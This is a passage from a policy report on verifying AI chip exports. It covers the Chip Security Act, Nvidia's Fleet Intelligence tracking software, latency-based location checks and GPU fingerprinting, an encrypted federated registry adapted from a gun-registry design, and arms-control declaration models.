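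The final wording was not yet public when Scott gave his approval. Eastland's sources said that the three bills had undergone "minimal changes", and she reported that under the Chip Security Act, Commerce would require either location tracking or inventory monitoring, which suggests that the choice of mechanisms survived. The record-keeping power probably survived too, since it was in every earlier version. It is harder to tell whether the confidentiality and kill-switch clauses survived intact, because the negotiators were working from both the Senate's and the House's texts, and a change of a few words in either clause could easily count as minimal.

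If the bill becomes law in December 2026 with the committee's deadlines, the first mechanisms will be due by December 2027. Rehman calculates that further mechanisms might not be required until about four years after enactment, and suspects that industry pressure lengthened the deadlines. Under the June amendment, Commerce would have 210 days from enactment to report to Congress on the available mechanisms, 270 days to propose regulations, and one year to make them final.

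### What it would cost

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of bills for Congress, expects the March version to cost the government $12 million from 2026 to 2031. According to CBO's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), BIS would need the equivalent of ten more full-time employees, at an average of $240,000 a year each. They would write the regulations, process licence applications, look for unlicensed exporters and prepare reports.

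Pay for these ten people makes up the whole $12 million. The estimate therefore seems to leave nothing for building a database, protecting it from foreign intelligence services or visiting data centres. Commerce would either rely on companies to do most of this or need more money. In the example above, 1,000 chips a month are unconfirmed, so each new employee would have to look into 100 a month on top of the work that CBO describes.

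CBO also found that the duty to supply information would cost companies less than $214 million a year, the level at which federal law treats a burden on business as large. It expects the companies to have the information already. The finding covers only firms that must answer requests but do not need an export licence. CBO does not count the cost of the security mechanisms themselves, because nobody is entitled to an export licence and new conditions on one are therefore not legally a mandate. The estimate is therefore almost no guide to what location checks would cost exporters or their customers.

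### Objections and replies

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other American chip companies, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster replied that Nvidia had privately told him that tracking was feasible. *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarised an interview in MIT Technology Review, quotes him as saying that Nvidia's representatives answered the technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the reporters' request for confirmation.

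Foster is a sponsor of the bill, so his account alone would be weak evidence. It became more believable on 30 November, when Nvidia announced that it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track the location of processors for government audits. The industry's objection also has little force against the bill's other options, since auditors have long counted equipment in warehouses. It is still reasonable to doubt that remote checks would work against a smuggler with physical access to the chip and months to work on it.

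Tracking could also make chips less secure. Remote checks need software on or near the chip that responds to an outside server, and a flaw in that software could affect every customer who runs it. The drafters evidently took this risk seriously, since the introduced text would have Commerce study whether further mechanisms would create "new vulnerabilities", and the June amendment has a clause against reading the law as a direction to "meaningfully undermine" a chip's cybersecurity. Owners who distrust tracking software might prefer audits, if Commerce let them choose. Neither clause addresses the risk that someone could steal the record itself, and audits would not reduce that risk.

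Other opponents worry mainly about honest companies and their customers. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* notes that the bill could create new compliance costs for Nvidia. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman compares the chip bills to a 1998 law he voted for, which put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites without American parts, and the American satellite industry suffered. He fears that AI chip buyers will also turn elsewhere, and points out that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier.

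The comparison fits the other two bills better than this one, which would attach a condition to sales rather than forbid them, though it is a useful warning about rules that make American products a nuisance to buy. The Huawei figures are for China, where other rules already restrict American chips, so they don't show that a buyer in Malaysia or Brazil would switch suppliers to avoid a location check. The number who would switch would probably depend on how intrusive the checks were and whether Huawei had chips to spare.

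Supporters also argue that tracking could make exports easier. The bill as introduced includes the hope that secure chips will allow "increased flexibility in export controls" and larger shipments to partner countries. The July 2025 draft went further, suggesting faster licences for chips with enhanced mechanisms.

Under the June amendment, however, Commerce only has to send Congress any recommendations it has for loosening the rules. A university or small cloud company abroad could therefore take on the checks and paperwork without getting easier access in return. Commerce can waive the requirements after giving Congress 30 days' notice if they put an "undue burden" on American competitiveness and other conditions are met, but the amendment has no similar provision for burdens on customers.

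## Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence and remote checks of chip location

Nvidia already keeps something close to a registry of its own chips, and it sets the rules for it. Its Fleet Intelligence software monitors data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units, which include Nvidia's AI chips) and sends a service in Nvidia's cloud each GPU's serial number, its condition and some information about its location. Nvidia announced the software in December 2025 as an optional maintenance tool. On 30 November 2026, before Congress had passed the Chip Security Act, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use the software for BIS audits.

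### From optional tool to requirement

A few months before it announced the software, Nvidia was denying that it tracked its chips. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned the company to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a weaker AI chip that Nvidia had designed for China to comply with US export limits. The regulator pointed to calls in Congress for tracking in exported chips. It also claimed that, according to American experts, Nvidia had mature technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely. It published no evidence that the H20 contained either. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors, and later argued that a built-in kill switch would help hackers. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs* quotes the company as saying, "We don't install secret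 tracking devices in our products."

This kind of accusation is hard to settle because nobody can easily prove that a chip with tens of billions of transistors has no hidden function. Nvidia repeated its denial in the December announcement, writing that its GPUs "do not have hardware tracking technology, kill switches and backdoors". The new software differed in that customers would install it themselves and could decline it. The announcement discussed power, temperature and failing parts, and did not mention export controls. But Tom's Hardware, citing Reuters, reported that the software could estimate where a chip was and Nvidia had demonstrated this only in private.

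Nvidia released the software free to all its data-centre customers in May 2026. In November, it began requiring cloud companies in Southeast Asia to enrol if they wanted to become official Nvidia partners, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Tom's Hardware in *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. Partners get preferred access to scarce chips. The requirement for all non-US neoclouds followed on 30 November.

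Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 GPUs. That is about 1% of the roughly 10 million AI chips Nvidia had shipped by late 2025. Most owners so far presumably enrolled by choice, so probably few of these GPUs were smuggled. The new requirement will increase the number of GPUs covered, but it applies only to neoclouds. A smuggler's shell company could avoid enrolling by claiming to be an engineering firm buying servers for its own use.

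### What the software sends to Nvidia

The customer installs a small program, called an agent, on each server and enrols the server with a code from Nvidia's website. The server appears in the customer's online inventory within about five minutes. The agent can read information from the server but cannot change any settings. Nvidia publishes the agent's source code, so customers can check what data it sends, though not what Nvidia does with that data.

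Nvidia's *Data Collection Rationale* lists what the agent collects. Some of the data identifies the machine, including each GPU's serial number and model and the server's name, public and private IP addresses, and disk serial numbers. The rest is a running record of the hardware's activity and condition, including temperature, power use, memory use and errors, how busy each GPU is, and how much data passes between GPUs.

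The agent doesn't collect the customer's models or data. However, if several thousand GPUs ran close to full power for two months with heavy traffic between them, anyone who saw the record could guess that the customer was training a large model. The list also includes separate readings for different kinds of arithmetic, and Nvidia notes that one of them helps in tuning models that are already in use. This amounts to partial workload monitoring. A customer who wants help with maintenance has a reason to share this much detail, but as far as is known, a company that enrols only because of export audits would send the same data.

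The table compares the service with the sample registry entry for a cancer institute's chip in Johor.

| Registry field | What Fleet Intelligence holds | Where the information comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Serial number | Yes | The agent reads it from the chip |
| Model | Yes | The agent reads it from the chip |
| Owner | The account that enrolled the server, which may belong to an operator or a tenant | The customer |
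| End user | Only if a cloud company's tenant also uses the service | The cloud company and its tenant |
| Site | A location for each group of servers, and a public internet address | Partly the customer |
| Date | When each server joined and left the service | Nvidia's service |

Location is the least clear of these. The published list of data has no entry for location or network delay, but Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence* release notes refer to a location field for machines. Nvidia's *Grouping and Tagging* says that customers sort their servers into "compute zones", each with a location. Customers set up the zones in the agent, which sends them to Nvidia. Tom's Hardware reports that the software can also estimate location from its readings and from network delay, so it is hard to tell how much of a location record Nvidia measures and how much the customer supplies.

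On newer chips the service also uses attestation, in which a device signs a statement that proves its identity or configuration to a remote party. According to Nvidia, the agent requests measurements of the GPU's firmware and settings, and the GPU signs them with a key that Nvidia can recognise as belonging to a genuine chip. A separate Nvidia server then compares the measurements with expected values and returns a pass or a fail. The check runs daily or whenever the customer requests it.

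A pass is good evidence that a genuine Nvidia chip with unaltered firmware is running somewhere, but it gives no information about where. Fleet Intelligence offers the check only for the two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. For an H100, which belongs to the older Hopper generation, Nvidia has to rely on reports from software on the customer's own server.

In version 1.3, Nvidia fixed a fault that had listed duplicate serial numbers for its GB200 chips. Such a fault is a nuisance in a maintenance tool, but in an export audit it could cast suspicion on an honest owner.

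### Who can see the records, and for how long

Customers see their own servers through accounts that their administrators control. When a cloud company rents servers to a tenant, both can use the service, and each sets its own alert rules, which the other can't see. BIS appears to have no account. According to Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*, Nvidia's press release describes the software as a way for customers to "verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits". This suggests that customers show BIS the records during an audit. Other press accounts say that Nvidia itself would do the verifying, which would give the company a much larger role.

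It is also unclear what Nvidia's own staff can see. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia does not automatically receive location data from every customer. But the records are stored in Nvidia's cloud, and the public internet address that comes with them often reveals the city.

Nvidia has commercial reasons to be interested in the records. If they showed that a customer's GPUs were always busy, Nvidia could tell how badly that customer needed more. Nvidia also operates hundreds of thousands of GPUs through its own DGX Cloud service. A government registry would raise other concerns, but the official running it would not usually be selling chips to the registrants.

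Host governments want to see some of this information too. Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, has urged Nvidia to disclose which companies buy its GPUs so that Malaysia can help prevent illegal re-exports, according to the Lowyat.NET article *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers*. His request is reasonable, since Malaysian officials could visit a site in Johor much more easily than BIS. For now, though, they would have to ask Nvidia or the cloud company for the records.

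Nvidia keeps the data for 365 days unless the customer chooses another period, according to its *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)*. This suits a maintenance tool and is better for privacy than a longer period, but it suits export control less well, because smuggling investigations can take years and US export rules generally require exporters to keep their own records for five years. A customer with something to hide could also shorten the period. For audits, it would be better to keep a short list of serial numbers, sites and dates for several years and delete the temperature and usage data much sooner.

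Fleet Intelligence customers can download an inventory report with Nvidia's digital signature, which lets an auditor check that nobody has edited it. The auditor could also see when each server first enrolled and when anyone removed it, according to Nvidia's *Get inventory report* page. Enrolling a server again does not reset the first date. The signature does not show that the contents are accurate, so if the customer entered the wrong location for a compute zone, the signed report would presumably repeat the error.

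### No published penalties or appeals

Nvidia has not explained what will happen to a neocloud that refuses to enrol or fails a check. TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities* noted that the company had disclosed no enforcement procedures or penalties. TecnoAndroid's Italian report, *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), added that Nvidia did not give a start date or say how it would verify locations in audits. None of the press coverage mentions a way to appeal.

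Nvidia can penalise a company without any formal process by refusing to sell to it. It has reportedly removed half of the Asian companies from its list of pre-approved buyers. For a neocloud, losing Nvidia as a supplier would be at least as serious as being refused an export licence. But a private supplier can generally choose its customers, so a company removed from the list because of a duplicate serial number would have no obvious right to an explanation or a hearing.

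Some companies will gladly accept the software if it gets them chips. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an American reseller with a hub in Malaysia, said his company would adopt it if that helped customers get approval. He also worried that new US rules on remote access to chips were delaying honest buyers. Nvidia has not promised faster approval to companies that enrol.

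### How a delay limits distance

A remote location check can be much less intrusive than Fleet Intelligence. It relies on the fact that no signal can travel faster than light. In optical fibre, light covers about 200 km in a millisecond. A basic version of the check has four steps:

1. A trusted server in a known place sends the chip a random number and starts a timer.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key that only it should hold.
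3. The chip returns the signed number, and the server stops the timer.
4. The server checks the signature, then works out how far away the chip could possibly be.

The random number stops the owner from recording an old reply and playing it back later. Because the signal has to travel both ways, each millisecond on the timer allows for at most 100 km of distance:

maximum distance in km = 100 × round trip in milliseconds

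If the server is in Kuala Lumpur and the reply takes 8 ms, the chip must be within 800 km. It can't be in Shenzhen, which is about 2,500 km away, because a reply from there would take at least 25 ms.

The true distance is usually much less than the limit, because cables rarely run straight, network equipment adds delays, and signing takes time. If signing took 2 ms of the 8, the signal travelled for only 6 ms and the chip was within 600 km. It is still safer to use 800 km, in case the owner had found a faster way to sign.

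The owner could also try to get around the distance limit with a radio link, since signals travel about 50% faster through air than through fibre. At that speed, a chip that replied in 8 ms could be up to 1,200 km away, which still rules out Shenzhen. To be safe, a verifier could assume 150 km per millisecond for every check, but this would widen the circle.

### Why a slow reply proves nothing

A reply that takes 40 ms means the chip could be up to 4,000 km away, a range that includes both Johor and Shenzhen. The chip could be in Shenzhen, or it could be in Johor with its reply delayed by a congested network, a busy server or a cable that takes a long detour. The check can therefore show that a chip is close but not that it is far away.

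To deal with slow replies, verifiers usually repeat the measurement and keep the fastest result. If 99 replies take between 30 and 60 ms and one takes 8 ms, the chip was within 800 km of the server when it sent the fast one, and the slower replies do not show that it was ever farther away. If every reply is slow, the verifier can try a closer server or send someone to check in person.

The checks could be unfair because slow replies will be most common where internet connections are poor. A university in a poorer country could fail checks that a large data centre next to a network hub would always pass. Under the March 2026 version of the Chip Security Act, a chip that the check could not clear would eventually be reported to BIS.

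The check also needs servers in the right places. The Chinese border is less than 150 km from Hanoi, so a server in Hanoi would need a reply in little more than a millisecond to rule out China. Few data centres outside the city could reply that fast, even if their owners were honest. Ruling out China is much easier for chips in Malaysia, which is farther away.

### How little a coarse answer reveals

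A circle with a radius of 800 km covers about 2 million square kilometres. Centred on Kuala Lumpur, it includes all of peninsular Malaysia, Singapore, much of Sumatra and part of southern Thailand. Someone who stole the result would learn that a chip was somewhere in that area, which would not help them find the building.

The registry could keep even less than this. If the rule is only that the chip must not be in China, the server could record "passed" and the date, then delete the timings. Otherwise, precise timings from several servers, collected over months, could narrow the location considerably. Fleet Intelligence gives up most of this privacy by collecting the public internet address of each server it monitors.

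A coarse location check can't show that a chip is still in the approved building, or even in the approved country. Johor Bahru, in Malaysia, is only about 20 km from the centre of Singapore. That distance changes a signal's round-trip time by about 0.2 ms, and ordinary network delays can vary by more. If a licence names a particular site, someone has to confirm it another way.

### Checking that the right chip replied

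A timed reply shows where a chip is only if it comes from that chip. An owner who copied a chip's secret key could put the copy in a decoy in Kuala Lumpur and move the real chip elsewhere, and the decoy would pass every check. Tee and Happel (2026) point out in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that Nvidia did not design its current key protection to withstand advanced attacks by someone with physical access to the chip. Such attacks require expensive laboratory equipment, but a smuggler with a large enough shipment might be able to afford it.

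They propose identifying the chip by the kind of manufacturing fingerprint that Sastry and colleagues suggested. In their test, many parts of the GPU race to read and increase a shared counter, and the order in which they reach it varies from chip to chip. The server supplies a number, called a seed, that changes the conditions of the race, so each seed produces a different fingerprint. The manufacturer would record fingerprints for many seeds before selling the chip. Later, the server would pick a seed it had not yet used and compare the chip's fingerprint with the record.

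Tee and Happel tried this on 24 Nvidia H200 GPUs rented through a cloud marketplace. They ran the test ten times on each GPU with each of two seeds, making 480 runs. For each GPU and seed, they used eight runs as the record and two as the later check. A single run matched the right GPU 98.8% of the time, compared with about 4% for a random guess. When they used the better match from two runs, accuracy rose to 100%, with a 95% confidence interval of 98.5% to 100%.

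The result is promising, but all 480 runs came from the same 24 GPUs, so it is weak evidence about millions of others. Tee and Happel have not yet established whether the fingerprints stay stable after years of use, transport or changes in temperature. They also did not test whether someone could simulate a chip well enough to fake its fingerprint. These gaps are normal for an early workshop paper, but a regulator could not yet base an accusation on the method.

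Timing is a further difficulty. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, while a round trip between Kuala Lumpur and Shenzhen takes as little as 25 ms. A variation of just 1% in the running time, about 29 ms, would be larger than the delay the server was trying to measure. Tee and Happel recognise this problem, which suggests that their current test is better suited to confirming which chip is present than to measuring its distance.

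The preparation looks manageable. A chip checked once a month for five years would need 60 seeds. With eight recorded runs for each seed, the factory would have to run the test for about 23 minutes per chip. Chips Nvidia has already sold could be checked this way only if someone trustworthy recorded their fingerprints where they are now.

Fingerprinting also poses a privacy risk, because a fingerprint can let someone recognise a chip without its owner's cooperation. Tee and Happel adapted their test from work by Hohentanner and colleagues, who had studied GPU fingerprints as a threat to the privacy of web users. A registry that held fingerprints for every AI chip would need to protect them much as it protects the names of end users.

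### Chips that are offline or in storage

Remote checks do not work on a chip that is switched off. A GPU sends no reply if it is in a warehouse, on a ship, away for repair or already smuggled. Some honest owners also keep their servers off the internet for security. A missing reply is therefore a reason to ask the owner for an explanation, but it is poor evidence of diversion.

Fleet Intelligence does at least record when each server last reported. Customers can have it automatically remove servers that stay offline for a set period, but it keeps a list of these removals and still includes the servers in inventory reports, so a missing chip stays on record.

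This helps only if the chip has been enrolled, and smugglers can divert a chip before anyone installs an agent. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors allege that smugglers showed inspectors dummy servers and shipped the real ones onward. Attestation would expose a dummy server that was supposed to be running, because it could not produce a valid signature, but it would not expose one that was supposed to be still in its crate.

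To notice chips that were never enrolled, Nvidia would have to compare the service's records with its sales, although many chips pass through server makers and resellers before reaching their users. Jensen Huang said, for example, that Nvidia had studied all of Megaspeed's deployments and "counted every one" of the GPUs, but even a perfect count of the chips on site could not show where the missing 50,000 were.

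Nvidia says it will continue to visit customers' sites after delivery. During these visits, it will need to open some crates and ask when any chips still inside will be installed.

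## The design for an encrypted, locally held US gun registry

A registry can keep its records on a server whose operator cannot read them. In *A Decentralized and Encrypted National Gun Registry*, Kamara, Moataz and colleagues (2021) designed one for American guns. Each county would control its own records, and the police could still trace a gun registered in any participating county. They built a prototype and tested it on invented records. They did not write about chips, so applying their design to chips is an inference.

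### Why the records had to be local and encrypted

Americans own about 400 million guns, but there is no national record of who owns them. The Firearms Owners' Protection Act of 1986 bars federal officials from using their rule-making powers to create one, though they can still ask about a particular gun during a criminal investigation (FindLaw, *18 U.S.C. § 926*). When the police recover a gun, staff at the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives search paper records by hand for its buyer. Kamara and colleagues report that these searches took four to seven business days on average and that only 65% of requests succeeded.

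According to *Aim High* (Brown Alumni Magazine, 2021), Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, asked Seny Kamara, a cryptographer at Brown University, whether a national gun registry could be decentralised, encrypted and voluntary. Wyden's office was drafting a bill that would offer counties money and other incentives to join. In each county that joined, an official would register guns and hold the key to the county's records, and the state would run a server to store those records. The draft banned bulk searches and let a county withdraw its data at any time. In the terms used for chips, each county would be a custodian in a federated registry.

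The lobbying arm of the National Rifle Association (NRA), one of the main opponents, dismissed the idea in NRA-ILA's *Hi-Tech Licensing and Registration is Still Just Licensing and Registration* (2021). As the title suggests, the NRA objected to registration itself, so better cryptography would not resolve its objection. Congress remains divided. A Senate bill from December 2025, listed in Open States' *S 3289* (2025), would require a searchable electronic database of gun sales. The GRIP Act, introduced two months later, would stop states and counties from spending certain federal grants on gun registries, according to *Crapo Joins GRIP Act to Block State Gun Registries*, from Senator Crapo's office.

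### Searching, splitting keys and calculating in secret

The design combines three cryptographic methods. Structured encryption lets a server search a database without decrypting it. Suppose an official registers a gun with the serial number 5501. In a simplified version, the official's computer uses a secret key to turn 5501 into a random-looking label, say Q7X2, and encrypts the owner's record. The server stores the encrypted record under Q7X2. To retrieve the record, someone with the key turns 5501 into Q7X2 and sends that label, called a token, to the server. The server returns the record still encrypted. Its operator can see the request for Q7X2 but cannot tell which gun it concerns.

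Secret sharing splits a key so that no single holder can use it. If the key is 471, the official can pick a random number, such as 925, as one share. The other share is then 556, because adding it to 925 digit by digit and dropping any tens gives 471. Either share alone is a random number that fits every possible key equally well.

An official can also split the key into three shares, any two of which are enough to recover it. One way is to draw a straight line on a graph that crosses the vertical axis at a height equal to the key, then give each holder one point on the line. Any two holders can use their points to find the line and therefore the key. One holder alone can't, because a line through a single point could cross the axis anywhere.

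Secure multi-party computation lets several parties calculate a result from their private data without showing it to one another. Suppose three custodians have 20, 35 and 10 thousand chips and want only the total. Each splits its number into three random parts that add up to it, keeps one and sends one to each of the others:

| | Part for A | Part for B | Part for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A splits 20 | 50 | −37 | 7 |
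| B splits 35 | −12 | 30 | 17 |
| C splits 10 | 4 | 22 | −16 |
| Each announces its column's sum | 42 | 15 | 8 |

The three sums add up to 65, the correct total, and nobody has revealed an original number. The method can't hide anything that a custodian can work out from the result. With only two custodians, for example, each could subtract its own figure from the total and learn the other's. The gun registry uses a more general form of the method, which can also run calculations such as combining the two shares of a key to make a token for a given serial number.

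### One trace from request to answer

The registry would have a shared directory that matches each serial number to a county. It resembles the index of serial numbers and custodians that would prevent double counting of chips, except that the directory is encrypted. Two organisations, called keyholders here, each hold one share of the directory's key. Kamara and colleagues call them custodians, but they hold no records. They must be organisations that would not conspire with each other, such as, in the paper's example, the NRA and the American Civil Liberties Union. Each county official gives shares of the county's key to three backups.

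Suppose a detective in Ohio recovers gun 5501, which its owner registered in a county in Oregon. The trace would work as follows:

1. The detective's computer splits the serial number into two shares and sends one to each keyholder.
2. The keyholders run a joint calculation on their shares of the serial number and of the directory key. It produces a token for 5501 and a small key that opens only that entry, both already split into shares.
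3. Each keyholder sends its share of the token to the server and its share of the small key to the detective.
4. The server puts the token together, finds the entry and returns it still encrypted. The detective's computer opens it and finds the name of the Oregon county.
5. The detective contacts that county's official. They run a joint calculation in which the official supplies the county's key and the detective supplies the search, and only the detective receives the resulting token.
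6. The detective sends this token to the server, which returns the matching record, still encrypted.
7. The detective and the official run another joint calculation to decrypt the record, and only the detective sees the result.

| Party | What it learns | What it does not learn |
|---|---|---|
| Detective | The county and the gun's record | Any other record |
| Each keyholder | That the detective searched the directory | The serial number and the county |
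| County official | That the detective searched the county's records, and how many matched | Which gun or owner the search was about |
| Server's operator | Which county's records the detective searched, which encrypted records matched, and whether anyone had made the same search before | The serial number and the contents of the record |

Brown University's *Brown researchers explore possibilities for an ultra-secure gun registry* (2021) emphasises that county officials would control which queries get an answer. That control is limited because officials cannot see what a detective is looking for. They can turn away a particular person, or refuse to decrypt the results if too many records match, but they cannot object that a search has nothing to do with a crime.

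This keeps investigations confidential, but it would make abuse hard to detect. The custodian of a chip registry with the same design wouldn't know who had looked up a company's chips, so it couldn't tell the company. One remedy would be to make each searcher leave an encrypted copy of the query and the reason for it, which an independent reviewer could open after a complaint.

Kamara and colleagues worry about misuse by people with authorised access. They mention a 2019 report that US immigration officers had used number-plate databases to profile "foreign-looking" drivers. They also warn that officials may point to privacy technology to justify collecting more data. They recommend that legislators set firm limits on police use before anyone builds such a system.

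### What the security proof covers

Kamara and colleagues define security by comparing the registry with an imaginary, perfectly trustworthy clerk. The clerk keeps all the records, answers permitted queries, and gives an attacker nothing beyond a fixed list of leaks. The registry is secure if nobody can tell whether they are dealing with it or with the clerk. In mathematical terms, a test program interacts with one or the other and outputs 1 or 0, and the definition requires that

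|Pr[output is 1 with the registry] − Pr[output is 1 with the clerk]| ≤ negl(k)

Here k is a security setting, roughly the length of the keys, and negl(k) is a number that shrinks extremely fast as k grows.

The proof covers an attacker who controls the server, one of the two keyholders and one of each county's three backups at the same time. It also covers an attacker who is a single county official. It does not cover two keyholders who conspire, or an official who works with the server's operator. It assumes that every party is "semi-honest", meaning that the party follows the procedure but may try to learn more than it should from the messages it receives.

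That assumption may be reasonable for county officials who answer to the same courts, but it is a much bigger one for rival governments, whose intelligence services might alter the software. Some cryptographic protocols withstand this kind of cheating, but they are slower, and the gun registry's tests did not include them.

The design leaks some information, mainly to the server's operator, who can see when someone repeats a search, when a directory entry changes, and how many records each county adds. Searches that combine several terms also reveal how many records share those terms. According to Kamara and colleagues, every encrypted database that can answer a search without reading all its records leaks something.

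These leaks would matter more for chips than for guns, because the number of AI chips in a country is more likely to be secret than the number of guns in a county. If a German company sold 5,000 chips to an Indian one, the server's operator would see 5,000 directory entries change while India's database grew by 5,000 records. The operator could guess that a sale had taken place without decrypting anything, especially if newspapers had mentioned a deal. Custodians could hide some of this by adding dummy records and sending updates at fixed times.

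### Speed, storage and cost

The prototype was fast enough for tracing. With 400 million entries in the directory, finding the county for one serial number took about a quarter of a second. Retrieving 100 records from a county's database took about a minute, nearly all of it spent decrypting them one by one through joint calculations. At that rate, a full trace that returns one record would take a little over a second.

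Adding records is slower. A batch of 10,000 guns took up to 48 minutes, or roughly a quarter of a second per gun. At that speed, two keyholders would need about two months to enter the world's 20 million AI chips, unless they ran several machines in parallel. The directory for that many chips would take about 5.5 gigabytes, which would fit on a phone.

The results for county databases are less convincing. Kamara and colleagues describe the system as practical for a country whose largest county has 50 million records, but they tested county databases of at most 100,000. They report that a county's search index grows with the square of the number of records. If that continued, a single index for 50 million records would take more than 400 terabytes. Splitting the records into 500 blocks of 100,000 would reduce this to less than 1 terabyte, but each search would then need a separate token for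 every block.

An American custodian of chips would probably have millions of records and face the same problem. The custodian could avoid most of it by allowing searches only by serial number, since the directory's simpler index grows in proportion to the number of entries.

All the test machines were in Amazon's Ohio data centres, so messages between keyholders in Washington and Geneva would take longer, although a customs officer could probably tolerate a few extra seconds. Data transfer between the keyholders would cost about $80,000 for 400 million additions and 400 million searches. Renting a server like those used in the tests costs about $850 a year, so one for each of the 50 states would cost more than $40,000 a year. Storage would add about $1,600 a year for California, the largest state. These figures leave out staff, security audits and the work of registering guns, which would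 presumably cost far more.

### When a county leaves or loses its key

A county can withdraw by destroying its key. Kamara and colleagues suggest keeping the key on a small hardware device plugged into the official's computer, so the official can take the county offline by unplugging it. The encrypted records would stay on the server, but nobody could read them without a key.

A county's withdrawal is final only if at least two of the three backups delete their shares of the key, because any two can rebuild it. The county has to trust them to do so, or the system has to change its keys regularly so that old shares stop working. The withdrawal procedure also doesn't cover the shared directory. Unless someone removed the county's entries, a search would still show that a gun had been registered there.

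If an official is offline, the detective can run the search with the backups, which adds about six seconds. Under the draft bill, this access would end after a set time, so the backups would then have to refuse requests. The backups' shares of the key could also be used to restore it if the official lost it. But if two backups had lost their shares as well, the county's records would be permanently unreadable, and the official would have to register every gun again.

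The directory is more fragile because its key requires both keyholders. If one lost its share or withdrew, nobody could search the directory. In the paper's example, the NRA could halt traces nationwide, except where the police already knew the county. A chip registry could use five keyholders and require any three, although any three could then conspire to misuse the key.

Easy withdrawal suits a voluntary gun registry better than it would suit a chip registry. A government accused of letting chips reach China could remove its key as soon as it was questioned. The charter could require a notice period, during which the backups would keep answering queries about chips already on record.

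### Which questions would work for chips

Kamara and colleagues thought their design could be useful for other decentralised systems that hold sensitive data. In a chip registry, countries could take the place of counties, and two bodies from rival countries could hold the keys. How well this would work depends on the question being asked.

| Question about chips | Could the gun design answer it? |
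|---|---|
| Who owns the chip with this serial number? | Yes, in a little over a second |
| Is this chip allowed to travel? | Yes, if the last joint calculation gave a yes or no instead of the whole record |
| Which chips does this owner have in one country? | Slowly: 5,000 records would take almost an hour, and limits on bulk searches might block the request |
| How many chips does this owner have across all custodians? | No |
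| Which ten companies are really one buyer? | No |

A gun trace starts with a gun that the police already have. A customs officer with a crate of chips, or a company considering buying second-hand servers, would also start with specific hardware, so the design would serve both well. It would also help with random inspections like those in Shavit's scheme. Nobody could draw a sample from the encrypted directory, but inspectors could pick serial numbers from the factories' lists and trace each one. Tracing a monthly sample of 12,600 chips would take about four hours of computing.

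But smuggling investigations often start with a suspicious company or a gap in its stock. When Nvidia could not account for about 50,000 of Megaspeed's processors, investigators had no chips in hand to trace. They would have wanted to know how many chips the company held in every country, but the gun design cannot add up records from several counties.

### What a total across custodians would need

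Other systems do run joint queries over several organisations' records. *VaultDB* (2022) describes a pilot in a clinical research network, whose members searched their combined patient records while each kept its own private. Secure computation replaced an "honest broker", an outsider whom every member would otherwise have to trust with the data. The pilot used the same family of cryptographic software as the gun registry and also assumed semi-honest participants. This is encouraging, but medical institutions that want to do research together have little reason to deceive one another.

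For chips, each custodian could count an owner's chips in its own records, and the custodians could then add up the counts as in the example with 20, 35 and 10 thousand. It would be harder to agree beforehand on who the owner is, because "Example Cloud Ltd" in one country's records may be "Example Cloud Pte" in another's. The custodians would also have to mark which records are current. The gun design deliberately keeps the old record when an owner moves or sells a gun, so that the police can follow the gun's history. If a chip registry did the same, a simple count would include chips the owner had already sold.

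The total would be too low if any relevant custodian did not take part, and wrong if any reported dishonestly. Secure computation hides each custodian's number but does not check it, so a country that entered 10,000 instead of 20,000 would make the total wrong without anyone seeing the false figure. If each custodian had published a cryptographic commitment to its records beforehand, it could not change them for the count without being detected, but the records might have been false from the start.

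If BIS asked every custodian to count one company's chips, the request would reveal its interest in that company, and an official in any of those countries could warn the company. The custodians could avoid this by running the count every month for all large owners, so that no request stood out. Hiding the owner's name from the custodians is also possible in principle, but they would then have to search their records through joint calculations, which would take much longer.

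Even correct totals can reveal too much when compared. An investigator who got the total for all custodians and the total for all except India could subtract to find the number in India, so the charter would have to limit which totals members may request. For many purposes, a yes or no answer would be enough, such as whether an owner has more than 100,000 chips. The same kind of joint calculation could produce that answer without showing the total to anyone.

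## Arms-control declarations and how to declare without disclosing

Rival governments already declare sensitive holdings to one another under arms-control treaties. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 is probably the closest model for a chip registry, because it covers ordinary factories as well as weapons. Some chemicals that can be used in weapons are also used in plastics and pesticides, and private companies make them in large quantities.

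### How countries declare their chemicals

The convention set up the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) to check that members comply. The treaty text, OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention*, requires each member to declare its relevant chemicals and factories within 30 days of joining and again every year. Each member must also name a National Authority to deal with the OPCW. A company therefore reports to its own government, which sends a declaration to the OPCW's permanent staff, the Technical Secretariat. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, members have declared 97 weapons production facilities and verifiably destroyed most of them.

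In a chip registry on this model, the National Authorities would be custodians, as would the Secretariat, which would hold copies of their declarations.

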